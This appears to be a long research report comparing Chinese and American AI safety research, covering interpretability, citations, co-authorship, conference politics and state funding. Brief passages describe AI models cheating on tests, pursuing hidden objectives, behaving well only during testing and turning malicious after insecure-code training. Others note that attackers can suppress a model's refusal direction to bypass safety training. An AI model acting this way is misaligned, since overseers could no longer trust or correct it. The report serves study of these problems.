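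Each d is the direction of one feature in the model's internal activity, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. For a sentence about a bridge in San Francisco, perhaps 50 of 32,000 features would be active. Researchers then try to work out what a feature means by looking at the other texts that activate it.

Fudan University's *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B. They cover every layer, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Google DeepMind had released more than 400 for its Gemma 2 models a few months earlier. The two releases are broadly comparable in scale, and both spare other researchers from training their own. Anthropic had already found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model that outsiders could not examine in the same way.

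Zhang Quanshi's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works on the theory of interpretability. It studies interactions, meaning effects that several words have only in combination. For two words a and b, the interaction is

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

where v is the model's score when it sees only those words. Suppose the score measures how strongly a model associates a phrase with death. If "kick" and "bucket" score 0.1 each on their own, both together score 2, and a blank input scores 0, the interaction is 1.8. A sentence of ten words has 1,024 possible combinations, which is too many for a person to examine. The group proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, only a small number of interactions have a noticeable effect on the model's output. One condition is that the model still works reasonably well when some words are hidden.

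This result helps show when a simple explanation of a complex model can be accurate. It is not directly connected to dangerous behaviour, so some definitions of safety research would exclude it.

Other recent Chinese studies look for the mechanisms behind safe behaviour. Concordia AI describes a study by researchers at City University of Hong Kong, Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft, who found that one main direction in a model's internal activity controls most of its refusals, while smaller directions are linked to things like tone and role-play. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University found components of image-reading models that react to unsafe requests before the model answers. Using these components to detect unsafe requests cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%.

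Such discoveries can also help attackers, because someone who knows which direction controls refusals can try to suppress it. The Hong Kong study shows that attackers can use such knowledge to bypass a model's safety training.

Researchers can also use interpretability to test whether alignment training has really changed a model. One Chinese method for unlearning reportedly makes models three to four times safer while reducing their general usefulness by only about 0.15%. Researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon examined several current unlearning methods and found that many only suppress knowledge, which returns after a little retraining. Testing only the models' answers would not have revealed that the knowledge was still there.

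By early 2026, research on the topic was common enough that *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* listed several new papers in a single issue. They include a Shanghai AI Laboratory study of the origins of "moral indifference" in language models and a Peking University paper on reactivating hidden safety mechanisms.

### Comparison with Western research

The available country data are old or too general. Toner and Acharya's finding that China was far behind the United States in interpretability rests on data that end around 2020. ETO does not break down its safety figures by topic, and the conference tracker has no figures by country.

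Data on language-model research in general suggest that the United States and China have fairly similar interests. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks the United States first and China second in every year from 2019 to 2024. Reducing false statements, improving reasoning and adapting models efficiently were major topics in both countries. Reducing false statements overlaps with alignment, but none of these topics is a good measure of alignment research.

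The United States has probably published more interpretability papers than China since 2019, because it started with a large lead. The gap in alignment training is harder to guess. China may even be ahead in recent output, given how quickly its research on language models has grown.

Chinese and Western research differ somewhat more in their questions than in their methods. The Chinese mechanistic studies described here are mostly about behaviour that researchers can already observe, such as refusals and jailbreaks. Some Western researchers look for goals that a model might be hiding. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. Chinese researchers investigate related questions about deception, but usually by studying what a model writes. These examples come from a small selection of papers, so the difference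 may be smaller than it looks.

Access to models could explain part of it. Anthropic's and Google's researchers can examine the internals of their companies' best models, while university researchers in both countries depend on models with downloadable weights. Chinese companies release many of these, so researchers at Chinese universities have much the same access as those at American ones.

### Is alignment training just product development?

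A common objection to counting alignment papers is that companies would do much of the work anyway. A chatbot that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers is a better product. In human ratings, Safe RLHF improved helpfulness even more than harmlessness. Chinese companies also need safety training to satisfy regulators, and a coding agent that cheats on its tests is of little use to customers.

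CMLKevin and Sun's account of Chinese companies supports this objection. They estimate that the main AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leaders consider delays too expensive and want senior researchers to work on capabilities. The estimate is informal and may already be too low for ByteDance, whose new safety department was covered in Concordia AI's newsletter in October 2026.

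Alignment training is arguably just as commercial in the West. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early form of RLHF in 2017 partly for safety reasons, and OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, which is both good for safety and what paying customers want.

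This reply is enough to reject a double standard, but it doesn't settle how the two countries compare. That depends on the share of each country's papers that are mainly about better products, which nobody has measured. Suppose the United States publishes 600 alignment papers and China 400, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the share is 70% in both countries, removing those papers leaves 180 and 120, and the ratio stays the same. If it is 60% in the United States and 80% in China, 240 and 80 papers remain, and the ratio doubles to 3 to 1.

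A useful way to separate safety research from product development is to ask whether customers would notice the problem a paper tries to solve. They would notice rude answers or code that doesn't run, but probably not a model that behaves well only during tests, or a supervisor that can no longer follow the work it approves. By this standard, the Chinese papers on scalable oversight and deception are hard to dismiss as product development, while much of the research on following instructions is not primarily about safety. Safe RLHF falls in between, because developers can use the same limit on harm to satisfy a regulator or to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon.

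## How often Chinese safety papers are cited, and by whom

American AI safety papers receive about 35% more citations on average than Chinese ones, but the two are about equally likely to be highly cited. Neither figure shows who cites the papers. In science as a whole, Chinese papers get more than half of their citations from researchers in China, so their influence abroad may be smaller than their citation totals suggest.

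### Two measures with different results

The Emerging Technology Observatory gives these citation figures for safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The last column shows highly cited articles as a share of each country's total.

| Country | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Share of the world's highly cited articles | Highly cited share of the country's own articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
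| United States | 48.1 | 1,643 | 30% | 13.9% |
| China | 35.5 | 916 | 16% | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 313 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Germany | 32.3 | 264 | 5% | 10.2% |
| Australia | 50.9 | 230 | 4% | 19.4% |
| Canada | 39.8 | 209 | 4% | 14.1% |
| India | 13.0 | 100 | 2% | 4.3% |

China would have matched the American share with just 25 more highly cited articles. Both countries' shares are above the world share, which is 10% by definition.

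China does worse on average citations per article partly because its articles are newer. ETO picks the highly cited articles separately for each year, while the average combines all six years. Suppose every article from 2019 has 100 citations and every article from 2024 has 10. A country with equal numbers of both averages 55, while a country with four 2024 articles for every 2019 article averages 28.

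If each country's output grew at a steady rate, the average Chinese safety article was about 3.2 years old at the start of 2026, and the average American one about 3.7. If citations also accumulate evenly over time, Chinese articles of the same quality as American ones would average about 41 citations instead of 48. The difference in age would then explain a little more than half of the gap in average citations.

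A few very famous papers also raise the American average. Highly cited American articles average 235.3 citations, compared with 171.8 for highly cited Chinese ones. The gap is much smaller among the remaining articles, which average about 18 citations for the United States and 14 for China. The 363 articles apparently from Google average 199.5 citations, and without them the American average would fall to about 43. Shrestha and colleagues found a similar concentration in research on AI bias, where most papers attract few citations and the most cited paper has nearly six times as many as the fifteenth most cited.

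The average measures total influence better, because a paper that thousands of researchers build on matters more than one that barely enters the top 10%, and the average reflects that difference. The highly cited share is a better measure of the general standard of a country's research, since a single famous paper hardly changes it.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) earlier editions support the finding that about the same share of each country's safety articles is highly cited. In the first edition, for 2017–2022, 58% of highly cited safety articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors. In the second, for 2018–2023, the figures were 44% and 18%. About 15% of American safety articles and 17% of Chinese ones were highly cited in the first edition, and about 15% of each in the second. ETO's changes to its affiliation data should affect these within-country shares less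 than the totals, because an article without a country is missing from both the country's highly cited count and its total.

Across AI research as a whole, the Emerging Technology Observatory found American authors on 36% of highly cited articles for 2017–2022 and Chinese authors on 31%, although China published far more articles. About 20% of American articles were highly cited, compared with 12% of Chinese ones. Chinese safety papers compare better with American ones than Chinese AI papers in general do, perhaps because fewer of them are routine applied work.

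### Comparing organisations

Tsinghua has more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation, but American institutions have the most famous ones. The last column of this table is estimated from averages published by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

| Organisation | Highly cited articles | Share of its safety articles | Citations per highly cited article | Citations per other article |
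|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 145 | 25% | 163 | 22 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 126 | 20% | 366 | 24 |
| Google (apparently) | 119 | 33% | 540 | 33 |
| Stanford University | 93 | 21% | 246 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 86 | 26% | 305 | 26 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 83 | 17% | 211 | 19 |

Tsinghua's ordinary articles receive nearly as many citations as Carnegie Mellon's, and a larger share of its work is highly cited. The two differ mainly in their highly cited articles, where Carnegie Mellon's average is more than twice as high. A handful of papers could explain this gap. If five of Carnegie Mellon's highly cited articles had 5,000 citations each, the other 121 would average 174, close to Tsinghua's average.

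Chinese companies also do well on average citations per article. Alibaba's safety articles average 77.9 citations and Tencent's average 73.6, compared with 70.5 for Meta and 59 for Amazon. Among the ten companies with the most safety articles, only Google and Microsoft have higher averages.

Conference reviewers judge quality without relying on citations. At ICLR 2026, they selected about 4% of papers for oral presentation. China led on the ordinary poster papers, but AI World found that about 30% of author affiliations on the oral papers were at Chinese institutions and 40% at American ones. Like the citation figures, this suggests that the United States is stronger relative to China among the very top papers than among those in the middle. The ICLR figures cover deep learning in general, so safety papers could differ.

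### Citations from compatriots

CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* gave the first detailed figures on who cites Chinese AI research. In 2010, China published half as many of the world's top 5% of AI papers as the United States, and by 2019 it published about as many. However, highly cited Chinese papers received only 35% of their citations from outside China, and American papers kept a lead in international citations. China now leads in high-impact AI publications, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025).

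American and Chinese researchers also cite each other little when they publish at the same conference. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined citations in NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021. Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received only 9% of the citations in American papers. This comparison exaggerates how much American papers neglect Chinese work, because the cited papers included older work from outside NeurIPS, published when China produced fewer papers.

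A fairer test compares how the two groups cite the same body of literature. Chinese work received 21% of the citations in Chinese papers, more than twice its share in American papers. American work received 41% of the citations in American papers and 34% in Chinese ones. This evidence is still weak because Zhao and colleagues could use only 1,792 of 9,460 papers after removing joint papers, papers from large companies and papers without author data. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found that citation links between the two countries in AI fell further below the level expected by chance up to 2021, so the two may have drifted further apart since.

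Citing compatriots is normal. According to *The increasing fragmentation of global science limits the diffusion of ideas* (2024), papers from 71 countries cited their own country's work significantly more than expected in 2017. It is harder to tell whether Chinese researchers do this more than others, because a large country produces many citations to all countries' papers, including its own, even if its researchers don't prefer compatriots.

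Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, corrected for size by subtracting each country's share of the world's papers from its share of the citations to its own work:

home bias = share of citations that come from the same country − country's share of the world's papers

A study of citations to articles in 461 leading journals across the sciences from 2000 to 2021 found that China had by far the largest home bias. Reducing each country's home citations to the expected level moved China from second to fourth place in total citations, behind the United States, the UK and Germany.

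Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, analyzed more than 44 million publications and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that China's home bias was comparatively low among five major countries and had been falling for about 15 years. They measured bias by dividing the actual home share of citations by the share in randomly shuffled data. The shuffling preserved publication years and each paper's number of references and citations.

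Much of the disagreement arises because one study subtracts and the other divides. Suppose researchers everywhere are three times as likely to cite a compatriot's paper as an equally relevant foreign one. A country with 4% of the world's papers would get 11% of its citations from home, and a country with 20% would get 43%. Subtracting each country's share of papers from its share of home citations gives 7 points for the small country and 23 for the large one. Dividing gives 2.8 and 2.1. Large countries therefore look more biased than small ones under subtraction and less biased under division, even though researchers in both have the same preference for compatriots' work.

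The number that stays the same in this example is the preference itself, which is three for both countries. It can be calculated from the figures of Qiu and colleagues:

| Country | Citations from home | Expected share | Difference | Ratio | Implied preference for compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 | 2.2 |
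| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 | 9.8 |

On these figures, China's preference is much stronger than America's but weaker than India's. The calculation probably overstates the Chinese preference, because papers collect citations in the years after publication, when China publishes a larger share of the world's research. Deng and colleagues handle this better by keeping the publication years fixed. But even with an expected share of 25%, the Chinese preference would be about 4, so China probably does differ from the United States.

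The reason for this home bias is less clear. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some Chinese researchers cite influential colleagues who may later judge their grant applications or promotions. In support, they found that in countries with a strong home bias, citations of domestic papers were less likely to be on a related topic than citations of foreign papers. Deng and colleagues point out that when a country leads a field, citing its papers may mean citing the best work.

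Foreign researchers also raise the home share by citing Chinese papers too little. If a paper has 60 Chinese and 40 foreign citations, 60% come from home. With the same 60 Chinese citations and 80 foreign ones, the share would be 43%. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* that other countries cite Chinese research less than their model predicts, and that American papers show almost no tendency to cite it. The model covers publications from 2000 to 2022 and accounts for distance and for how much each city's research attracts citations in general.

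None of these studies measures home citations to AI safety papers. If the correction by Qiu and colleagues applied unchanged to those papers, the averages would fall from 48.1 to about 40 for the United States and from 35.5 to about 20 for China, and the American lead would grow from 1.35:1 to about 2:1. China's corrected average should probably be higher than that, because safety researchers publish mostly in English and on open preprint servers, where foreign readers can easily find their work. Home citations could also have lifted some Chinese papers into the top 10%, so the equal shares of highly cited papers are uncertain too.

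### Chinese work in international reports and reviews

Governments and safety researchers often learn about the field from reports that summarise hundreds of papers, so being cited in one is another sign of influence. The most prominent is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which draws on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, including China. It has 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI (2026).

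Nobody has published a count of how many of these references come from Chinese institutions. The reference list gives authors' names but not their employers, and you can't tell where someone works from a Chinese surname. If Chinese institutions contributed to the same share of these references as they did to ETO's safety articles, the number would be about 170. A lower count would not necessarily show neglect of Chinese research, because the report also covers crime, labour markets and other subjects outside technical safety.

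Two of the 24 senior advisers on the contributor list, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are at Tsinghua, and one of the 24 members of the writing group, Kwan Yee Ng, works at Concordia AI. None of the 18 companies named as industry reviewers is from mainland China.

Chinese researchers had a larger role in the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of a conference in April 2025. Two of the eight members of its planning committee were from Tsinghua, and about one in eight individual contributors worked at a mainland Chinese organisation. The paper also lists the earlier research agendas it draws on. One, listed under "Ji", is probably Peking University's survey of alignment. Most of the others come from Western researchers, companies and government bodies.

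Chinese participation in such a project shows that the organisers wanted Chinese expertise or support, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese papers shaped the content. The use of the Peking University survey, if that is what "Ji" refers to, is more direct evidence, though a survey's influence comes partly from how well it organises other people's results.

The research consultancy Arb Research reviews technical AI safety every year for people in the field. For its 2025 review, it processed every arXiv paper on alignment and all posts on the Alignment Forum, and organised about 800 links. The review describes Chinese academic safety research as growing and refers readers to a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", but gives no figures by country. The researchers it names for each topic are mostly at Western organisations.

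Arb Research's review puts Chinese work at a disadvantage by leaving out security and misuse. This excludes much of the research on deliberate attacks, where China publishes more than the United States. The review also draws on a forum where Western researchers post much of their work. A low Chinese presence in the review would therefore show limited influence on one research community, but would be poor evidence of low quality.

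### Western use of Chinese datasets, benchmarks and models

Researchers can also use Chinese work in their experiments. Citation counts don't show this kind of influence, because a dataset behind a paper's main result adds one citation, the same as a study mentioned in passing.

In 2025, Arb Research thought Alibaba's open model Qwen might be the only Chinese model with a large Western user base. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that year that his company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service.

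Western safety researchers use Qwen as well. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained several models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that some then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of how traits such as flattery appear in a model's internal activity, also used a Qwen model.

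These experiments depend more on a Chinese product, Alibaba's Qwen models, than on Chinese safety research. Researchers need models whose weights they can download and retrain, and Qwen offers these in many sizes. Qwen's popularity gives Alibaba some indirect influence, because results from Qwen may not hold for other models, but it does not measure the quality of Alibaba's safety work.

Reuse of a safety dataset is better evidence of influence than a citation. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built *WildGuard* (2024), a tool that detects harmful requests and answers, and tested it on several public datasets. These included BeaverTails and the Safe RLHF data, both from the Peking University group, so the American tool's measured performance depended partly on how Chinese researchers had defined harm.

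A few examples cannot show how common such reuse is, and convenience may explain part of it. BeaverTails, for instance, is free, large and already labelled.

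## Joint papers by US and Chinese researchers

China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook the United Kingdom, but Americans still write most of their safety papers without a foreign co-author. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, base both findings on the Country Activity Tracker, another ETO tool. They left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and nobody seems to have published a newer series for safety.

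China's first place is weak evidence of how close the relationship is. In ETO's figures for 2019–2024, China has 2.7 times as many safety articles as the UK. If American researchers chose partners at random from foreign safety researchers, they would write far more papers with Chinese colleagues than with British ones.

In AI research as a whole, American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 papers together in about a decade, according to ETO data in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Researchers from no other two countries wrote as many together. The UK and Australia were China's second and third most frequent partners, far behind the US.

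### Why the number can rise while the share falls

Reports of closer ties and reports of separation often describe the same papers. A joint paper counts towards both countries' totals, so its share can be calculated from either side. Suppose joint papers double while Chinese output quadruples and American output grows by half:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with Chinese authors | 1,000 | 4,000 |
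| Papers with American authors | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Joint papers | 200 | 400 |
| Joint share of Chinese papers | 20% | 10% |
| Joint share of American papers | 10% | 13% |

The share of a country's papers that are joint falls whenever its total grows faster than its joint papers. In this example, China seems to be working less with the United States, while the United States seems to be working more with China.

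AI research followed a similar pattern. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) studied almost 500,000 papers from AI journals and conferences up to 2021. It found that a growing share of American papers had Chinese co-authors, while the share of Chinese papers with American co-authors fell slightly after 2017.

Chinese science in general shows the same effect for all foreign partners together. In the totals given by Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, China's papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025. Papers with only Chinese authors grew much faster, from 464,000 to 1.08 million, so the international share fell from 23% to 18%. (The study is a conference draft and contains at least one slip: it gives the growth of China's total output as 54%, but its totals imply 117%.)

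The newest figures for US–Chinese papers come from one conference. *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, by Knight for the magazine WIRED, found 141 joint papers in 2025, or 2.7% of those analysed. In 2024 there were 134 among 4,497 papers, or 3.0%. The drop in share is small enough to be chance, but joint papers clearly did not keep pace with the best past years.

Joint papers may also have become a larger share of American safety papers and a smaller share of Chinese ones between 2019 and 2024, when Chinese output grew much faster than American output. This would have happened if the number of joint safety papers tripled, for example, but nobody has published the actual figure.

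### How far the two research networks have separated

One way to avoid choosing a denominator is to compare the number of joint papers with the number expected by chance. Gallo and colleagues did this for almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They built random versions of the world's collaboration network in which each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of collaborations. They checked whether each pair of countries worked together more or less than in the random networks.

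The number of joint papers by US and Chinese researchers can grow and still fall below the number expected if partners were chosen at random. In a simplified example, suppose the United States has 1,000 international collaborations and China accounts for 10% of the available partners. Random choice would produce about 100 joint papers. Years later, the United States has 2,000 collaborations and China accounts for 30% of the partners, so random choice would produce 600. If the actual number rose from 100 to 300, it tripled but is now only half the number expected by chance.

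Gallo and colleagues found that the US–Chinese link has fallen further behind in this way since the 2000s, even though the number of joint papers increased. In 2017–2021, the United States worked significantly more than expected with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. China's 17 partners were mostly neighbours and countries with old ties, such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

The UK and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China. South Korea, Singapore and India did the opposite, while France, Canada and Japan moved closer to both. Researchers in countries such as Canada and Japan can therefore still connect work in the United States and China.

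The random networks do not account for distance or language, which would limit collaboration between American and Chinese researchers to some extent in any political climate. But distance and language have not changed since 2000, so they cannot explain why the gap widened.

The separation also seems to vary by subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences. In 2020–2024, US–Chinese work made up about 12.4% of international collaboration, more than any other pair of countries. The share was about 15% in web search and information retrieval but only about 8% in machine learning, whose conferences publish much of the safety research.

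International papers of every kind became much rarer in machine learning during those years, possibly because many papers were missing affiliations. A paper without affiliations counts as neither international nor industrial, so this would also explain why the share of machine-learning papers with a company among the authors fell sharply, to 11%, although companies such as Google are very active in the field. Li and colleagues suspect that US–Chinese tension was partly responsible for the decline in international papers, but that is doubtful, because international papers grew to 40% of the total in computer vision despite the same tension.

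### Politics or China's own growth?

American policy has made joint work harder. The Trump administration has made it more difficult for companies to hire foreign researchers, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), while China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers them large grants. Fewer Chinese researchers moving to the United States probably means fewer joint papers later, because emigrants often keep writing with former colleagues. A computer scientist at an American public university said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that his department now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

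Fear of investigation also deters collaboration. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) cites research by Geng, Wu and Chen that links the programme to a substantial fall in US–Chinese co-authorship. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that the two countries' partnership in AI peaked in 2019.

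Ren Mengye of New York University told the same magazine that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. That impression is too bleak, since WIRED counted 141 joint papers at a single conference. But Ren also described colleagues who worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university, and paper counts can't include collaborations that researchers are afraid to start.

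The competing explanation is that Chinese researchers need foreign partners less than they used to. Authors based in China led 40% of the roughly 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American computer science publisher, put out in 2025, twice the share in 2020. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking University and Tsinghua now top a ranking of where elite AI researchers work. A student in Beijing who once had to look abroad for an expert on a topic may now find one nearby.

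Wagner tested the political explanation by comparing fields. If security rules were driving Chinese and foreign researchers apart, joint work should have declined most in fields with military uses. The international share of Chinese papers fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and similar fields, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other health-related fields. This is good evidence that security policy was not the main reason for the decline across science, but weaker evidence about the United States, because the data combine all of China's foreign partners. Chinese computer scientists could have replaced American co-authors with Australian ones without changing the international share.

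Some researchers may have kept working with the same partners but changed their wording. In a preliminary sample of computer science abstracts, Wagner found that the word "jamming" became half as common in papers from Chinese institutions after 2018, while it became almost five times as common worldwide. Such changes can affect any count that relies on keywords, but safety counts are probably not much affected, since "adversarial" became far more common in the Chinese papers than in the worldwide sample.

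AI may also have reduced the need for some co-authors. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration*, a study of papers in the journal PLOS ONE, found that authors from non-English-speaking countries worked less often with native English speakers after 2022. One possible reason is that chatbots now do some of the writing and editing those co-authors used to do.

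China's growth probably explains most of the fall in the joint share of Chinese papers. Recent policy cannot have started the gap that Gallo and colleagues measured, because it began to widen long before the China Initiative. But China's growth doesn't explain why the number of joint papers almost stopped rising. Li and colleagues cite Stanford HAI figures in which the number of US–Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021. The pandemic was keeping researchers at home then, but fear and visa problems probably contributed too, and both continued after the pandemic.

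### Which safety topics rivals could study together

The case for cooperation is that an AI system that escapes control in one country could do damage in another. An expert writing for Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) argues that some of these risks are too large for any country to handle alone. In one Cold War precedent from the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

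Critics answer that safety research can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues divide this objection into four risks and judge how serious each would be in four areas of work:

| Area | Makes AI more capable in general | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
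| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim someone has made about an AI system, such as which data a model was trained on or how much computing power its developer used. It is fairly safe to share because an inspector who confirms a known figure learns little about how to build a better model. Rivals would also be more likely to trust a method they had designed together.

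Even so, an inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips might learn how the centre's security works. A country that helps design the checking method could also plant a backdoor that lets its own false claims pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. That would make a backdoor harder to hide, but it would not limit what inspectors see on a visit.

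Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's files. They carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the same reason, they produce little new research, so successful work on protocols would barely affect a count of joint papers. Countries can also push for standards that favour their own companies.

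Infrastructure includes shared software and computing clusters, which a partner could use to build more powerful models instead of testing safety. Evaluations are sensitive because testers try to bring out everything a model can do. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a research technique, and developers later used it to improve their products. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also draw on knowledge that governments protect.

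Researchers in both countries already work together on some of these sensitive topics, as in the SafeProtein study of toxic proteins. Such a project is less risky than it sounds, because the team published its results and any rival could read them. Beyond the published results, a partner gains access to unpublished data and the other team's practical skills.

The four ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out alignment training and interpretability, two of the largest areas of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues mention RLHF as an example of a safety technique that also improves model performance. By that reasoning, joint work on alignment training would be harder to defend than joint work on verification.

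The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that only the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities, but that companies join discussions of technical standards for robustness and adversarial testing. Cooperation on robustness and adversarial testing is practical because both countries have many researchers who study attacks and much of the knowledge is already public.

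### Government talks and conference access in 2026

The two governments began a dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to Concordia AI, whose newsletter described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. Further talks were on the agenda after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump in the autumn. Unofficially, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* takes such meetings as a sign that cooperation between researchers is more feasible than official policy suggests.

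Joint papers by US and Chinese researchers have never depended much on diplomacy. They multiplied in the 2010s, when the two governments hardly discussed AI. A government dialogue on AI would probably increase co-authorship more by making researchers less afraid of working together than by setting up joint projects.

In the same year, a mistake by the NeurIPS conference showed how fragile these contacts are. On 23 March, it published a handbook that linked to a broad US sanctions database, which lists dozens of Chinese organisations, and said it would not accept papers from sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation urged researchers to stop working with the conference unless it changed the rule. Several senior researchers resigned from their roles at NeurIPS.

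NeurIPS withdrew the rule after four days. It apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars only people and organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals list, which is much narrower. US law forbids almost all dealings with those on it.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential state-backed body, did not reverse its response. It had announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding travel to NeurIPS 2026 and would no longer count papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its projects. One Chinese scientist who used to help run the conference's reviewing told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit, for fear of hurting their careers.

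NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December. If the number of Chinese or joint papers there has fallen, the boycott will be an obvious reason, and researchers may have sent the same work to another conference. An analyst would therefore also need to check ICML and ICLR before concluding from this year's figures that the two countries are drifting apart.

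## State funding for trustworthy and safe AI research

Most Chinese safety papers come from universities and state-backed laboratories, which depend heavily on public money. The government publishes some of its calls for research proposals, and these favour explainable and robust models, protection against attackers, and control over what AI systems produce.

The two main funders are the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which supports basic research, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry has run a larger programme, Science and Technology Innovation 2030, which also covers hardware, software and practical uses of AI. One million yuan is about $140,000.

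| Call | Planned budget (million yuan) | Grant size (million yuan) | Wording related to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation 2030, 2021 | 534 | about 25 per task | possible "new problems and new challenges" |
| Innovation 2030, 2022 | 472 | about 30 per task | "safe and trustworthy" AI (draft); laws for trustworthy AI |
| NSFC major plan, 2024 | not given | up to 0.8, or about 3 | AI safety or security as one small-grant topic |
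| NSFC special call, late 2024 | 35 | 2–3 | trustworthy testing, controllable models, content and values |
| NSFC major plan, 2025 | 48–60 | 0.4, 3, or 8–12 | poor robustness and explainability |
| NSFC major plan, 2026 | 22–30 | 2, or 3–5 | poor robustness and explainability; safe decisions by robots |

The averages per task and the totals for 2025 and 2026 are calculated from the published figures. A task can include several projects, so individual Innovation 2030 grants may be smaller than the amounts in the table.

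### NSFC's plan for explainable AI

The major plan's full title is "Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods". NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022) lists poor explainability and weak robustness to adversarial examples among the problems. These problems are relevant to safety, but the plan's three aims are broader: to understand the mathematics of deep learning, to combine learning with explicit rules, and to use AI in science. Medicine, biology, physics and materials science were already prominent in NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023).

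Hong Kong Baptist University's notice of the 2024 call lists 人工智能的安全性问题, which can mean "problems of AI safety" or "problems of AI security", as one of 11 topics for small grants. Each grant was worth at most 800,000 yuan over three years, according to a notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

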